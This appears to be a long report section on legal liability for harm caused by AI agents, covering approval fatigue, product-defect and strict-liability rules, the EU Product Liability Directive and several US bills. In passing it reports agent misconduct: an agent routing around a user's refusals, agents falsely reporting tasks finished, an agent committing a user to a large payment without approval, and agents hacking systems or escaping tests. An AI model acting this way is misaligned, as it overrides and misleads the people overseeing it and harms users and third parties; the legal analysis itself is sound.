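A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. Blaming the nearest person protects the system and its maker.

An approval request can put a user in this position. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports in which people approved a request that gave too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. A developer can later cite the user's recorded approval.

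Refusing an agent's requests for permission may not help either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, one interviewee described refusing several requests, after which the agent carried on by another route. Checking the agent's own account of its work has limits too. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a group of agents for two weeks, and in several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

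Some users deserve the blame they get. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending them after others questioned whether they existed. Looking up a case is an ordinary part of a lawyer's job, so the lawyers had the skill and the opportunity to prevent the harm.

The other case is harder to judge. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao's question is whether the agent presented the commitment for approval. It didn't, so Heyneman had no chance to refuse it. He chose to let an agent negotiate overnight, which is a reason for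 him to bear part of the loss, but a developer could have required approval before any agent committed its user to a large payment.

Shifting blame to users also weakens developers' incentives to make agents safe. If clicking "approve" makes the user bear the loss, a developer can reduce its liability by adding more approval requests, even if people then read each one less carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue". If a click had legal weight only when the request clearly described the consequences, developers would have a reason to write better requests instead of adding more.

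### Whether only design can prevent misuse

Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, argues that telling users to be careful will not work across thousands of them, because some will always be tired, distracted or foolish, and that only the designer can prevent their mistakes. He gives the example of an aeroplane whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and adjacent. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake as they came in to land, until somebody put a small rubber wheel on that lever.

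Wentworth concludes that manufacturers should usually pay for harm from misuse, even deliberate misuse. A company whose product does more good than harm could raise its price and keep selling, so this wouldn't amount to a ban. The main historical example is workers' compensation. After employers began paying for injuries regardless of fault, they installed safety devices and enforced safety rules, and accident rates fell.

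Anthropic's experiment supports the point about design, since an automated check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. But Anthropic's terms gave it little liability for users' losses, so liability can't have been its main reason for building the check. Removing interruptions is attractive in itself, because among business customers, people using the automated mode completed about 25 per cent more code changes. Developers need less legal pressure to build safeguards that also save users time.

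Wentworth also overstates how little users can do. Yan's participants stopped more than half of the unrequested actions, and preventing half of the harm is valuable even if some users are always careless. Wentworth's argument requires only the weaker claim that liability adds little to the care users already take. The approval data make that claim plausible but don't prove it.

Deliberate misuse is a harder case for the theory. One commenter pointed out that a user can refrain from malice without any effort, whereas a designer has to anticipate an opponent who adapts. Wentworth replied that the manufacturer should pay the victim and then recover the money from the wrongdoer. This is close to Hay and Spier's residual liability, because the manufacturer ends up paying whatever the wrongdoer can't.

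Another commenter argued that the victim can often prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else. Locking an heirloom in a vault is easier than designing a backpack that can't carry stolen goods. Similarly, one authorisation check in the gym's booking software would have stopped Andrew's agent. If the agent's developer always pays for the whole loss, the maker of that software has less reason to add the check.

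Higher prices don't always reduce harm, either. If a few determined criminals cause the harm, a higher price mostly drives away honest customers, as in Hay and Spier's example.

The proposal to make developers liable to their users would also need to limit disclaimers, or it would change little. A commenter predicted that companies would use standard terms to pass the loss back to their customers, as AI developers already do.

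## How fault and product-defect rules treat a user's mistake

A standard contract can pass a loss back to the user only where the law allows it, and product liability law often doesn't when someone is injured. But product liability law still needs a rule for harm that a faulty product and a careless user cause together.

### How a court decides that an agent was defective

In most American courts, the injured person has to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer and show that the producer should have used it. For an agent that deletes files, that might be the same agent with an undo feature. Courts weigh the cost of the safer design against the harm it would prevent, so the test is close to negligence. In the worked example, the undo feature costs $0.6 million and prevents $1.0 million of harm, so an agent without it is probably defective. An agent without the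 checking model probably isn't, because that safeguard costs more than it saves.

Some states also use a consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California lets victims use either test, but allows this one only for products that people can judge from everyday experience. People expect a car to stop when the driver brakes, but it is much less clear how often they expect an agent to pay the wrong person. The test also gets weaker as a product's faults become well known, because ordinary consumers then expect those faults.

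Finally, a product can be defective because it came with inadequate warnings or instructions. Producers generally have to warn about risks they knew or should have known about, unless the risk is obvious.

The alternative-design test works best for safeguards that people can see. A victim's lawyer can point to a rival agent that has an undo feature, but would find it far harder to show that different training would have produced a model that leaves other people's data alone. Buyers also have trouble judging training, so the market and the law both put the least pressure on developers to improve that part of safety. Herbosch suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which the developer would be strictly liable. The victim would no longer need to describe an alternative design, but would still have to show that the data was poor.

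Victims also have to prove that the defect caused their loss. If an undo feature would have halved the harm, nobody can say for certain which victims it would have saved. Herbosch proposes borrowing a rule from medical malpractice called loss of chance. If the missing feature had an even chance of preventing a $2,000 loss, the victim would recover $1,000.

### When a warning replaces a safer design

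The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law, has changed its view on warnings. Its 1965 summary let sellers assume that people would read and follow a warning, so a product that was safe when used as directed wasn't defective. Under its 1998 summary, a warning that leaves a significant risk isn't a substitute for a reasonable safer design. State courts can follow either summary.

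The difference is large in the worked example, where users lose $4.0 million a year if the agent has no safeguards. Suppose a warning costs $10,000 to write and makes users careful enough to prevent 5 per cent of the harm. The developer has to compensate users if its agent is defective, and λ is zero.

| Rule | What the developer adds | Developer's cost | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
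| A warning is enough | Warning | $0.01m | $3.80m | $3.81m |
| A warning doesn't excuse a missing safeguard | Warning, confirmation step and undo feature | $0.91m | $0.95m | $1.86m |

Under the first rule, the developer can avoid liability by spending either $10,000 or $900,000, so it chooses the cheaper option and writes the warning. The warning alone would have to prevent 70 per cent of the harm to do as well as a warning with both safeguards. If λ rises to 0.3, the developer includes the confirmation step but not the undo feature, the same choice it would make with no liability.

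Developers also tend to add more warnings under this rule. Adding a twentieth risk to the list takes almost no effort, although it makes users less likely to notice the others. If one of the listed risks then harms a user, the developer can use the list as evidence that the user was careless.

A good warning helps with risks that are too expensive to remove. Telling users which kinds of payment the agent tends to get wrong would help them decide what to check. Herbosch accepts this but notes that the risks of complex AI systems are hard to convey fully.

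### Foreseeable misuse and shared fault

Producers have to design for how people actually use a product, including some misuse. Misuse usually defeats a claim only if the producer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and approving an agent's request without reading it is highly foreseeable. Anthropic's own experiment with paid testers would make it hard for the company to argue that it expected users to catch dangerous commands. Using such research against companies may make them reluctant to publish it, although a court could still order them to hand over their internal results.

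A user's carelessness can reduce the damages they recover even if it was foreseeable. Most American states cut a victim's damages in proportion to their share of the fault, and many of these states award nothing if the victim was mostly to blame. A few other states bar victims who were even slightly careless from recovering anything in a negligence claim.

Suppose the agent in the worked example has a confirmation step but no undo feature, which makes it defective, and users lose $2.0 million a year. If courts put 40 per cent of the blame on users, the developer owes $1.2 million. Adding the undo feature costs $0.6 million and avoids that liability, so the developer adds it. The developer would leave the feature out only if users bore more than 70 per cent of the blame. Reducing damages for a user's fault therefore does little on its own to weaken the developer's incentives.

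It can do more damage when combined with other limits. If victims recover only for a lost chance, the $1.2 million bill falls to $0.6 million, which is no more than the feature costs. If half of them also never claim, the bill falls to $0.3 million and the developer leaves the feature out. States that award nothing to a victim who was mostly to blame create a bigger problem, because a developer there owes nothing to users who clicked "approve" if it persuades courts to put 51 per cent of the blame on them.

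A defect rule also gives users a reason to be careful, if courts set the standard correctly. An agent with both safeguards isn't defective, so its users bear the remaining $1.0 million. Reviewing payments costs each user $2 a year and saves $3, so they review them. The total cost is $1.8 million, the same as under conditional liability, and users don't have to prove that they read a request.

When the agent harms a stranger, the user's fault matters in a different way, because the stranger can sue both the user and the developer. In some states, each pays only for its own share of the fault. A developer there gains from blaming the user even if the user has no money, in which case the stranger never recovers the user's share. Where the stranger can collect the full damages from either of them, the developer covers whatever the user can't pay, as under residual liability.

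### Companies that blamed the user in court

According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Google argued in a German court that people who read its AI search summaries can check them and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this defence in June 2026 and held Google liable, because the summaries are Google's own statements and part of its business.

That seems right when the summary is about someone else. A reader who checks the summary protects only themselves, and the person it falsely describes can't make other readers check. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because an AI summary wrongly identified him as a sex offender. Schneier thinks the German ruling could be devastating for Google's summaries if it holds, since tests found mistakes in about 10 per cent of them. He would welcome a response from Google that made such errors very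 rare. Google could also show fewer summaries, which would be a loss where they are accurate and useful.

A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument from a deployer. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a discount, which the airline then refused to give him. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that the correct rule was on another page of its website. In 2024 the tribunal found the airline negligent. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

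These two cases concern false statements, so neither decides whether an AI product had a defective design. The American case that came closest to deciding this was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, died by suicide. The company mainly argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at an early stage of the case and allowed most of the claims to continue, including claims against Google.

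The judge held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction should help people harmed by agents, because making a payment or deleting data looks much more like a product operating than like the expression of an idea. But the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or whether anyone else was at fault.

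OpenAI has blamed the user more directly. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in a California court over his death by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI argued that his misuse of the product had caused or contributed to the harm. It pointed out that its terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid bypassing its safeguards, and said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

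This is OpenAI's argument, not a court's finding. OpenAI could have foreseen that teenagers would use ChatGPT without permission, and it had acknowledged three months earlier that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The repeated referrals to help are a better defence because they concern what the product did. But they also suggest that the system had detected the danger many times, so a court could ask why it continued the conversation.

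### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has settled several of these questions in the victim's favour, but only for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), covers products that reach the market or enter service on or after 9 December 2026. Agents on sale before then stay under the older laws, but a substantially new version would probably come under the new ones.

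Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law. Germany published its version on 27 October, but Austria's government hadn't yet sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the older law for a while.

The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether a business sells it or gives it away. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, such as a hobbyist's agent. A business that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer, even if another company built it. The model's developer can also be liable as the maker of a defective component, and the victim can then claim the whole amount from either company.

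Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and its effects when combined with other products. According to the directive's preamble, ordinary lapses of concentration are foreseeable, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer therefore can't lower the standard just by telling users to expect mistakes.

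European victims should also find it easier to prove their case. Suppose an agent deletes a family's photographs. If the family shows that its claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court will presume that the agent was defective if the developer refuses, or if the agent obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect was likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The company that trained the model therefore takes on some of the burden of explaining its training.

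Developers keep some defences. They don't have to pay for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. This makes the directive less strict than a rule that holds developers liable even when the product has no defect. But a developer that still controls its agent can't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the fault, or that the agent lacked an update it needed to stay safe.

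Under EU product liability law, a court may reduce or refuse damages to a user whose mistake contributed to the harm they suffered. If the agent harms somebody else, the user's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes that person. For example, if Andrew's agent had destroyed a stranger's photographs, the developer would have had to pay the stranger in full, and could then have tried to recover some of the money from Andrew under national law.

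The directive also stops developers from limiting or excluding this liability to the injured person by contract, so Anthropic's cap of six months' fees or €100 would have no effect for the harms the directive covers. But businesses can still divide the loss among themselves. A deployer that has promised to indemnify OpenAI against third parties' claims would probably have to reimburse it, so OpenAI's incentive to make the agent safe would still depend partly on whether its customers can afford to pay.

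The directive's biggest limitation is that it covers only some harms. Companies can't claim at all, and people can claim only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. The directive would cover damage to a laptop used for both work and family life, but not the loss of client files stored on it, because data used for work is excluded.

The list does not include pure financial loss. A victim can recover money lost because of an injury, such as wages, but not money that an agent sent to the wrong account. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about companies that sell agents, and notes that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer. None of the $2,000 losses in the worked example would qualify if they were mistaken payments, so s would stay at about 0.1. The directive therefore gives developers more reason to prevent an agent from deleting a family's photographs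 than from sending the family's money to the wrong account.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split over the issue in October 2026. Socialist and Green members want new AI liability rules, while centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act, the EU's main law regulating AI, is enough. Regulation may well prevent some accidents, but it wouldn't compensate someone whose agent paid a stranger.

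### The AI LEAD Act and California's AB 316

The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, would cover many of the losses the EU leaves out, because its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. It is less clear whether businesses could sue, because the bill's definition of a claimant is broad enough to include companies, but its list of who may bring a case names only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general. PocketOS might therefore have been unable to claim for its lost database.

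Under the bill, victims could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The defect claim applies however careful the developer was, and covers misuse the developer could reasonably have foreseen. For a design claim, the victim normally has to show a reasonable alternative design. But the bill counts training, the choice of training data and "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of the design, so a developer couldn't argue that it hadn't designed the agent's behavior. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident, much as Lior suggested for a self-driving car that runs a red light.

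The bill wouldn't require a developer to warn about risks that are obvious to an ordinary user, though it presumes that no risk is obvious to a child. This exception applies only to claims about warnings, so as people learn that agents make mistakes, developers would have less need to warn them but would still need a reasonable design.

Section 201 would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive a user's or deployer's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm from the product. Compulsory arbitration clauses and class-action waivers would probably become unenforceable. The bill doesn't define an unreasonable limit, but a $240 cap on a $50,000 loss is an obvious candidate. Section 201 doesn't mention indemnities, so developers might still try to use them to pass third parties' claims on to business customers. The section would be more effective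 if it covered indemnities too.

Durbin and Hawley's bill counts users as deployers, because its definition includes people who run an AI system for their own purposes. A deployer is liable as a developer only if it substantially modifies the product or deliberately misuses it. A user who gives a vague instruction or approves a request too quickly has done neither. But if the developer is insolvent or can't be brought before an American court, the deployer may have to pay in the developer's place.

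Under this rule, the developer pays first and the user covers any shortfall, the reverse of Hay and Spier's residual liability. This gives businesses a good reason to buy from developers that can pay for the harm they cause. The rule makes less sense for individuals, since someone who installs a free agent from an unknown developer could owe whatever that developer fails to pay. Limiting the rule to businesses would fix this.

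According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the law would apply to any lawsuit begun after it passed, even if the harm came earlier. This gives a developer that expects the bill to pass a reason to be careful now, though it can't change design choices developers have already made.

California has already passed a narrower law, AB 316, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. The law also applies to users, so in California Andrew couldn't have avoided liability by saying that the agent acted on its own.

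Under AB 316, a developer can still blame the user. Defendants can argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The law also doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't already, because the victim still has to prove negligence or a defect.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley has also proposed a law on hacking by agents, with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that under the existing hacking law, prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. That is difficult when no employee asked for a break-in. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could plausibly claim not to have known. That is a better reason to think a company should have prevented the next break-in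 than to think it knew about the break-in as it happened.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how the AI Agent Accountability Act would change the law for both developers and operators, the people or businesses running the agent. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims.

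Before the bill came out, Roll Call reported that Hawley planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The version 葉 describes is tougher on developers, because failing to take reasonable measures is closer to ordinary negligence than to recklessness. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would struggle to deny knowing what its models could do, since it was testing them for hacking ability. The dispute would be over whether its precautions were reasonable. Andrew would probably not be liable, because he asked whether he could move up a waiting list and had no reason to expect a break-in.

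This division makes sense for hacking, where the developer knows far more than the user about what the model can do. But the bill would do nothing about an agent that makes a bad payment or deletes its user's own files.

### The RISE Act and professional users

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a bill introduced by Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, would protect developers from civil claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish, and keep up to date, the specification that guides the model's behaviour and a model card describing how it tested the model and where the model performs badly. Reckless or deliberate misconduct would remove the protection.

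The RISE Act resembles operator liability in De Chiara and colleagues' model of an expert with an AI adviser. Professionals have the training to check advice, and many carry insurance, so their clients can usually collect damages. The model also shows that operator liability works best if buyers can see how much safety work the developer has done. The disclosure rules are meant to let buyers see this, which makes the bill a better proposal than a simple disclaimer.

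The formula for harm to third parties shows where this approach could fail. The developer's share s would be zero. If the professional is liable for the whole loss and insurance pays it, then u and σ are both 1, so w equals λ. The developer would then add the undo feature only if λ were at least 0.6. A hospital that tests tools before buying them might put that much pressure on the developer, but a lawyer working alone probably wouldn't. A model card also describes average performance on chosen tests, which may be a poor guide to how often the model will invent a case in one area of law.

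Insurers could help by charging professionals less for using safer tools, but they would need accident records for each tool. A compromise would protect developers from liability only for errors that the professional could reasonably have caught. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* would still be responsible for citing invented cases, while a developer would remain responsible for faults that no ordinary check would expose.

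| Measure | How it treats the user's role | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | User's fault can reduce the user's own claim but not a stranger's | Applies to products marketed from 9 December |
| AB 316 (California) | Developers can still blame users, but nobody can blame the AI's autonomy | In force since 1 January |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Developer is liable despite foreseeable misuse | Introduced September 2025, not passed |
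| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Operator is liable only for knowingly risking a hack | Introduced October 2026, not passed |
| RISE Act (US) | Professional user bears the liability if the developer discloses enough | Introduced June 2025, not passed |

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the introduction of the Hawley–Murphy bill on 1 October. The three federal bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

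## Proposals to make developers liable without fault

Someone who sues over a defective agent still has to show what was wrong with it. Under strict liability, they would only have to prove that the agent harmed them and how much they lost. Several proposals from 2026 would apply this rule to AI developers, but each limits who can claim or which harms count.

### What courts would no longer have to judge

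American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in this category, because its guardrails are bound to be imperfect and some risk remains even if everyone is careful. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not need to follow cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable care, and developers would still have an incentive to invent safeguards that no court yet requires.

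Victims have a related problem getting evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, points out that a few laboratories make the choices about design, training and safety internally, where victims can't see them.

Suppose the agent in the worked example harms strangers, who can sue only the developer. The agent has the confirmation step, but the developer is careless because it left out the undo feature, and the strangers lose $2.0 million a year. If they can prove carelessness for only a quarter of those losses, the developer owes $0.5 million and won't spend $0.6 million on the undo feature. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still recover 60 per cent of their losses before the developer adds the feature. Victims who can't tell which agent harmed them recover nothing, with or without strict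 liability.

Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, objects that norms for AI are too new for existing tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply it consistently. The Institute for Law & AI replies that liability works even when people disagree about how likely harms are. Frazier's objection is much stronger against negligence than against strict liability, because a court doesn't need settled norms to add up a victim's losses.

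Judges may still be reluctant to make this change, though a legislature could make it with a one-sentence statute. Porcaro notes that judges have traditionally looked for a risk of physical injury or property damage, and an agent that breaks into a computer usually causes financial loss or data theft.

### Near misses and catastrophes

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody might be liable for a rogue agent, has developed the fullest version of the argument. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) identifies two gaps in current law. Victims must prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's loss. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes closing the first gap by applying to frontier AI the same strict liability that covers dynamite and pet tigers.

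The second gap matters because some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its AI causes a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $50 million. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $25 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it, even under strict liability.

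Weil proposes making the developer pay for part of this risk in advance. When an AI causes a small harm that could have been a disaster, the court would award punitive damages for the possible harm that the developer could not have paid for. In the example, that missing liability is $950 million a year, so if near misses happen in 2 per cent of years, each award would need to be $47.5 billion.

The remedy works only if near misses are common enough. The table assumes that the safeguard halves both near misses and catastrophes, and that the developer can pay at most $50 billion for either.

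| Near misses for each catastrophe | Award needed | Yearly saving to the developer from the safeguard | Does it buy the safeguard for $200m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $47.5bn | $500m | Yes |
| 10 | $95bn | $275m | Yes |
| 3 | $317bn | $100m | No |

Awards this large would face serious legal obstacles. If the near miss caused $10 million of actual harm, a $47.5 billion award would be 4,750 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards much above nine times the compensation will be constitutional. A developer that had just paid $47.5 billion would also have few assets left to lose, so it would have less reason to prevent the next accident.

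The court would also have to estimate how likely the near miss was to become a catastrophe. If the chance was 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 20, the right award falls from $47.5 billion to $4.75 billion, and experts on AI risk disagree by more than a factor of ten. Ordinary strict liability avoids this problem because the court waits for the harm and then measures it.

Weil also admits that developers might eliminate the near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. For example, a developer might train its model to stay out of the kinds of system it has broken into before, but leave it just as able to escape from a test. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large risk. The gym booking probably doesn't meet this condition, but the Hugging Face breach probably does, since tighter containment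 and faster monitoring would help against a much worse escape.

Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. Eastland reported that on 9 October the White House's new AI task force told companies to immediately disclose incidents involving their models and threatened unspecified consequences for delay. Near-miss damages would need a firmer disclosure duty, with a penalty for concealment that exceeds the award.

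These difficulties affect whether liability should lead regulation or support it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung want tort law mostly to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem. His argument is persuasive for harms a developer can pay for. For larger harms, a court setting near-miss damages has to make the same guesses about risk as a regulator would, usually with fewer technical staff.

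### What the bills would cover

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

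Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes another discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule fits the gym booking well, but "unintended" leaves room for dispute over whose intention counts. If a fraudster uses an agent to empty a stranger's account, the fraudster intended the result, so the developer might owe nothing, even if a simple safeguard would have prevented the theft.

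The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. It covers only catastrophes, which it defines as any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

None of the harm at PocketOS, the gym or Hugging Face comes close to meeting the bill's definition. But the definition is broader than the bill's name suggests, because it counts deaths and injuries over 12 months across all of a developer's models. If many hospitals used one company's AI and its mistakes killed two patients a week, the company would pass 100 deaths within a year. A developer that expects to stay just under the threshold has much less reason to prevent one more death than a developer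 that expects to end up just over it.

The bill allows few defences. The developer can't argue that it was careful, or that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. The bill makes no exception for harm that a malicious user intended, and it doesn't reduce the developer's liability when the victim was careless. Victims have six years from discovering the injury to sue, alone or as a class.

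The ARCH Act applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, though each state may change this threshold. The threshold protects small companies, but it is based on computation rather than danger. A developer that trained an equally dangerous model with fewer operations would escape liability, and this becomes easier as training methods improve.

An Illinois bill from February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), takes nearly the opposite approach. A developer that publishes a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, not if it was merely careless. Publishing a safety protocol costs far less than following it, so the bill would remove most of the legal reason to buy expensive safeguards.

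| Proposal | Harm covered | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act draft | Harm to third parties | Even if it took reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Harm to third parties | When its model's action was unintended |
| ARCH Act (model bill) | Catastrophes, whoever the victim is | Whenever its model caused the harm |
| Illinois bill | Critical harms | Only for intent or recklessness, if it publishes the documents |

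### Keeping the loss from moving downstream

Making developers liable has little effect if they can pass the cost to someone else. The ARCH Act addresses this partly through joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of the responsible companies. That company can then seek contributions from the others.

Suppose a model causes $2 billion of damage, and a court assigns 60 per cent of the responsibility to the developer of the original model and 40 per cent to a second developer that retrained it. The second developer can pay only $100 million. If each company owed only its own share, the first would pay $1.2 billion and the victims would be left $700 million short. Under joint and several liability, the first developer would also have to cover what the second could not pay, so it would pay $1.9 billion and the victims would recover everything.

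The first developer therefore has a good reason to care who builds on its model and whether they can pay, while the second risks only its $100 million. The drawback is that the first developer pays for decisions it may not have been able to control.

Under the ARCH Act, only companies that count as frontier developers share this liability. A small firm that removes a model's safeguards seems not to be covered, although victims could still sue the firm under ordinary law.

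The ARCH Act would also override terms of service that cap liability or require arbitration, and would void any contract that requires a party that isn't a frontier developer to indemnify one that is. A company like OpenAI then couldn't make the software company and the hotel in the earlier example reimburse it for damages it had to pay. The developer could still raise its prices to reflect the risk, but customers would at least learn from the higher price, in advance, how dangerous the developer expects its product to be, whereas an indemnity surprises them afterwards.

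The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) summarises a companion bill that would place AI models under existing state product liability law. The bill would also apply joint and several liability and void contracts that shift a developer's liability to others.

Read literally, the ARCH Act's ban on indemnities would void the liability insurance that developers would need to pay their victims, because a liability insurer promises to indemnify and defend its customer. The bill's drafters presumably didn't intend this, and one sentence exempting insurers would fix it.

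### Developers that can't pay and insurers that won't cover them

Shavell's classic paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) argues that companies that can't pay for the harm they might cause take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity. They also have little reason to buy insurance, since part of it would cover damages they couldn't have paid anyway. Negligence preserves the incentive to take care somewhat better than strict liability does, both in this case and when contracts cap damages. In the catastrophe example, though, neither rule is enough, because removing the developer's entire liability would save only $50 million, while the safeguard would cost $200 million.

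Compulsory insurance is one response. If the developer had to carry $500 billion of coverage, the insurer would expect to pay out $500 million a year, and the safeguard would reduce that by $250 million. The developer would buy the safeguard if its insurance premium fell by the same amount. The insurer must therefore be able to check whether the safeguard works, because a premium that is the same with or without the safeguard gives the developer no reason to install it.

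According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil's framework would require more insurance as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities grow, and would reserve punitive damages for uninsurable risks. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), a report on American liability and insurance, recommends much the same combination, with strict liability for only some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses.

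Private insurers probably wouldn't sell one company $500 billion of cover, and the premium for a policy with a much lower limit would reflect only a small part of a catastrophe's cost. Some insurers have been avoiding even much smaller AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several, including Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard insurance forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. However, the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for faulty AI tools in 2025.

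These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A hotel without cover has more reason to choose a safe agent, which raises λ, but it is less likely to be able to compensate a stranger whom the agent harms.

Even where developers can buy insurance, it might cost more than the extra safety is worth. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would greatly increase duplicate insurance. Many people already have insurance against injury, and they would pay again, through higher prices, for the developer's insurance against the same injury.

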